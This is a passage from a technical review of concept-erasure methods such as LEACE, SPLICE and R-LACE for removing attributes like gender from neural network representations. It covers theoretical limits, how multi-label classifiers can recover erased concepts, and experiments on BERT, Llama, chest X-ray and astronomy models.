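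BERT also still predicted the right kind of word for each gap. The table gives the total probability it assigned to nouns in the subject gap and to verbs in the verb gap. For comparison, Hernandez and Andreas repeated the test with subspaces found by INLP.

| Removed | Nouns as subject | Verbs as verb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Noun subspace, 4 dimensions | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Verb subspace, 3 dimensions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
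| Noun subspace from INLP | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Verb subspace from INLP | 0.82 | 0.38 |

INLP's larger subspaces also damaged BERT's ability to tell verbs from other words, which the experiment was meant to leave alone.

The small removals did not erase all linear information about the concept. The verb probe distinguished seven classes, six for verb tags and one for all other words, and the means of seven classes can span up to six dimensions. If they span all six, removing three dimensions cannot make them equal. But a researcher can test whether a model uses a particular subspace without erasing every trace of the concept, and a smaller intervention is easier to interpret.

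### Protecting information the task needs

LEACE minimises the total change to a representation, regardless of which changes matter for a task. If a concept and a task are correlated, as gender and profession are, erasing one can damage the other. Holstege and colleagues therefore propose SPLICE, which, for a two-class concept and a two-class task, removes the concept's difference of means and leaves the task's unchanged. This is possible as long as the two differences are not parallel. Of the projections that do both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the representations least.

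They tested it on the last layer of three Llama models, using prompts about people in various professions. Each profession had two scores for how male it is, one based on stereotype and one on fact. "Plumber" has a high stereotype score, while "waitress" has a low factual score because the word itself refers to a woman. They aimed to erase the stereotype information while keeping the factual information.

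Before erasure, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0. After LEACE or SPLICE, it multiplied them by 0.79 to 0.88, close to 1, which would mean no effect. The table gives the corresponding factors for the factual score.

| Model | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
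| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in all three models, but in the two Llama 2 models it raised the effect far above its original level. So preserving the relationship between representations and the task label does not guarantee that the model behaves as before. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLICE sometimes fails in middle layers, and that it can change the representations more than LEACE because it prioritizes preserving the task relationship.

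### What perfect erasure costs

Hiding a concept from every possible classifier, including nonlinear ones, requires the erased representation to contain no information about it at all. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) bounds how much other information can survive. If X is the original representation, Z the erased one and A the concept, then perfect erasure implies

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

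The left side is the information that the erased representation retains about the original. The right side is the uncertainty that remains about the original given the concept's value. The bound assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that each occurs with only one value of the concept.

Under these assumptions the right side equals H(X) − H(A), so the unavoidable loss can be small. For example, identifying one of 150,000 equally common words, half labelled male and half female, takes 17.2 bits. The label accounts for one of those bits, so an eraser can keep at most 16.2. An eraser can reach this limit by numbering the words in each group from 1 to 75,000 and keeping only the number. Every number then belongs to one male and one female word, so no classifier can do better than guess the label.

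This eraser loses only one bit, but its output would be useless to a language model because the two words that share a number need not have anything in common. The bound measures the amount of information, not whether later layers can use it. When the representations are not equally common, finding the best pairing is NP-hard, although a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the best solution.

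Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information, unless its designers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and removing it would then be at least as hard as finding it.

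## How a many-class classifier can recover an erased two-class concept

Linear erasure stops linear classifiers from predicting a concept directly, but a later classifier's predictions can still reveal it. A linear classifier with two labels splits the space with one hyperplane, so its predictions reveal only which side a representation is on. A linear classifier with four labels can split the space into quadrants, and knowing the quadrant can reveal a concept that no single hyperplane separates.

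### What two labels can reveal

Engineers might erase gender from representations of biographies, train a linear classifier on them to predict professions, and expect its predictions to be unrelated to gender. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, examined when this expectation is justified. They call representations log-linearly guarded if no softmax or logistic classifier improves on a constant guess of the concept by more than a small tolerance. They measure the improvement in bits, and for a balanced two-class concept it can be at most one bit. With a tolerance of zero, guardedness is the equal-means condition from the previous section.

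The risk is that the profession classifier, like the layers of a network, turns information that a linear classifier cannot read into a form it can read.

This does not happen with two labels. The profession classifier computes w·h + b and outputs only whether the result is positive. A second classifier that predicts gender from this output can either give the same answer in both cases or give one answer for positive scores and the other for negative ones. Either way, the two classifiers together are equivalent to a single thresholded linear classifier on h. If no such classifier can predict gender, knowing the predicted profession does not help.

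The theorem assumes that the concept and the later label both have two values, that no representation lies exactly on a boundary, and that classifiers round their probabilities to two fixed values, such as 0.9 and 0.1. The rounding matters because a threshold can still predict the class well when the class means are equal. In the previous section's example with outliers, a two-label classifier that outputs the sign would leak 0.53 bits. The theorem does not cover this case, because a rounded classifier could already predict the class.

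Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for accuracy that needs no rounding. Suppose that half the people are women and that no linear classifier predicts gender with an accuracy above 50% + ε. A linear classifier that chooses between two professions must then assign each profession to men and women at rates that differ by at most 2ε. If the rates differed by more, guessing gender from the predicted profession would be more accurate than that limit allows. With a limit of 52%, for example, the rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points, however unequal the professions are.

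### Four quadrants

The exclusive-or from earlier sections is the simplest counterexample with more labels. The concept is "yes" at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and "no" at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the two classes have the same mean and no line separates them.

A four-label softmax classifier can name the quadrant with the weight rows (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), all multiplied by a positive number α. With α = 1, the point (1, 1) gets these results:

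| Label | Concept | Score | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right | Yes | 2 | 77.6% |
| Upper left | No | 0 | 10.5% |
| Lower left | Yes | −2 | 1.4% |
| Lower right | No | 0 | 10.5% |

The two "yes" scores sum to zero for every input, and so do the two "no" scores. No other weighted sum of the scores helps a linear classifier either, because it is also a weighted sum of the original coordinates. After softmax, though, the "yes" labels have a total probability of 79% and the "no" labels 21%. For a point (x₁, x₂), the difference between the two totals is

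tanh(αx₁) · tanh(αx₂),

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its input. The product is positive exactly when the coordinates have the same sign, which is when the concept is "yes". As α grows, softmax approaches argmax and the difference approaches 1 or −1.

The guarantee therefore holds for the linear scores but fails once the classifier applies argmax, or softmax, its smooth version. The boundary between any two labels is still a straight line, but the classifier picks a label only where that label's score is the highest, so several lines can enclose its region.

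Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any set of hyperplanes through the origin, as long as the concept has a single value within each region they form. To get a region's row of weights, they add the perpendicular vectors of the hyperplanes that have the region on their positive side and subtract the rest. Each hyperplane that separates the correct region from another then raises the correct region's score relative to the other's. The construction uses one label per region, and its predictions can reveal almost the full bit of information about the concept.

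In the four-point example, a line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four points correctly, so even a two-label classifier would recover some information about the concept. The gap between two labels and K labels widens with more points. If K points are spaced evenly around a circle, for an even K of at least 4, and alternate between "yes" and "no", both class means are at the centre. Any line cuts off a run of neighbouring points in which one class outnumbers the other by at most one, so its accuracy is at most 1/2 + 1/K. A K-label classifier with its weights on the same circle identifies every point correctly.

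| Points and labels | Best accuracy with one line | Accuracy from the predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 16 | 56% | 100% |
| 64 | 52% | 100% |

### Gender in biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues tested their theory on about 390,000 short biographies. They compressed BERT's representations to 256 dimensions and removed gender with R-LACE, a method that trains a projection against a linear gender classifier. Afterwards, the accuracy of new linear classifiers at predicting gender was less than 2 points above that of always choosing the more common gender.

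One test measured how much gender information ordinary profession classifiers leak. For each of 15 pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, the researchers trained a two-label classifier to predict the profession and a second classifier to predict gender from the predicted profession. Another test measured how much a classifier could leak if built to do so. The researchers trained both classifiers together to predict gender, so the labels passed between them were unrelated to professions.

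| First classifier | Number of labels | Gender information recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict professions | 2 | Little |
| Built to reveal gender | 2 | Some, but less than from the original representations |
| Built to reveal gender | 4 to 8 | Almost all |

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the leak in the second row to R-LACE not generalising perfectly to new examples. Another possible cause is that R-LACE protects against ordinary logistic classifiers, but the theorem requires protection against rounded ones.

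The classifiers in the last row form a small neural network with 4 to 8 hidden units, and earlier studies had already shown that such networks can recover gender after linear erasure. The new finding is that the hidden layer can be a softmax classifier with only a few labels. This does not show that an ordinary classifier for many professions leaks as much, because the many-label results cover only classifiers built to leak gender, and nobody chooses profession labels to reveal gender.

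Holstege and colleagues provide indirect evidence about ordinary classifiers with all 28 professions. LEACE reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession correctly. The gap fell from 14.2 to 12.1 points when they kept the original output layer, and to 13.1 when they retrained it. This gap does not measure how well the predictions reveal gender. Accurate predictions reveal some gender information anyway, because some professions are mostly male or mostly female.

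### When the task label is known

In the quadrant example, a linear classifier can read the concept from the second coordinate once the sign of the first is known. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a similar leak is unavoidable when a two-class concept is correlated with a two-class task. Linear erasure then cannot hide the concept both overall and within each task class, unless it also makes the means of the task classes equal. The overall difference between the concept's means is the sum of a part from within the task classes and a part from the correlation with the task. Hiding the concept overall makes this sum zero, so if the correlation part is not zero, the within-class part cannot be zero either.

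They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. The table gives AUROCs on new patients for representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The tube classifiers also received the diagnosis, and their scores measure how well they detected tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

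| Classifier | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, better of linear and nonlinear | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, nonlinear | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The last column shows a version of LEACE that makes the concept classes' means equal within each diagnosis. It removes up to two directions instead of one, and it deliberately keeps any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis. With K concept classes and T task classes, it can require removing T(K − 1) directions, which is 28 for two gender classes and 28 professions.

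Some of the linear leakage in the table is sampling error, because few patients had a tube without a collapsed lung. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same images they used for testing, the linear AUROCs within the two diagnosis groups were 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after erasure within each diagnosis. So the leak the theorem predicts is present here but small. Nonlinear classifiers recover much more. In tests on face photographs, with 85 attribute pairs and four image models, linear classifiers had average AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554 on new data after LEACE, while small nonlinear networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

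### Language models

Earlier work had argued that a language model's output layer could not recover a concept erased from the final representation, because the layer is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this argument holds for the token scores but not for the predicted token. *LEACE* also acknowledges in a footnote that another classifier can recover an erased concept from softmax probabilities.

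Someone who sees the probabilities of all tokens can even reconstruct the whole representation that remains after erasure, if the differences between the tokens' weight rows span all d dimensions. This is possible because the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores, which is linear in the representation. They can then use any nonlinear classifier to look for the concept in the reconstructed representation.

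The biographies experiment did not test how much a model's predicted tokens reveal about an erased concept in practice. That amount may differ from what the experiment found, because the output layer was trained to predict text rather than to recover the concept.

Later nonlinear layers may restore a concept that was erased at an earlier layer. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, observed this in AION-1, a transformer for astronomical data. They used LEACE to erase a galaxy's spatial extent, a continuous property, from the output of the first of 12 blocks. The share of the variation in spatial extent that a linear probe could explain fell from 0.903 to 0. Immediately after the next block's attention step, it returned to 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure.

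The erasure still had a lasting effect. At the end of the network, a linear probe explained 0.865 of the variation in redshift, a proxy for a galaxy's distance, down from 0.918 without the erasure. A control eraser fitted to shuffled labels reduced this share by only 0.011. Zhang and colleagues measured spatial extent on the average over all tokens, so individual tokens may still have encoded it linearly. The recovery therefore does not prove that the second block decoded a nonlinear representation.

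Other evidence suggests that models can make little use of the information that linear erasure misses. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used concept scrubbing to remove syntax from models for translation and semantic parsing, which converts sentences into formal expressions. The paper concludes from the models' performance that they used mostly linearly encoded syntax. It also reports that linear probes confirmed the removal, but such probes cannot detect any syntax that remains encoded nonlinearly.

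### Protection against nonlinear classifiers

Full protection requires a representation with no information about the concept. Equalising the classes' covariances as well as their means gives only partial protection. It would remove the concept in the quadrant example, but not in the circle with eight points, where the two classes already have the same mean and covariance. Quadratic erasure methods like this also backfired in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), whereas LEACE reliably made features harder for networks to learn.

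Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes match. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, instead train a nonlinear encoder. They train a decoder to reconstruct the original representation from the encoder's output and the gender label, and they penalize any dependence between that output and gender. Both studies used BERT's representations of biographies.

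| Representation | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Projection onto 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Projection onto 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Nonlinear encoder | About 56% | About 74% |

Always choosing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. The projection onto 150 dimensions removes 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions, although removing one is enough to hide gender from linear classifiers.

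Simai and colleagues prove that their method removes gender and nothing else if the encoder's output is exactly independent of gender and the decoder reconstructs every representation perfectly. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of all other information in the representation, which is false for biographies in which some professions are mostly male or female. Training does not guarantee the first two conditions, so near-chance accuracy at predicting gender shows only that the classifiers they tried could not recover it.
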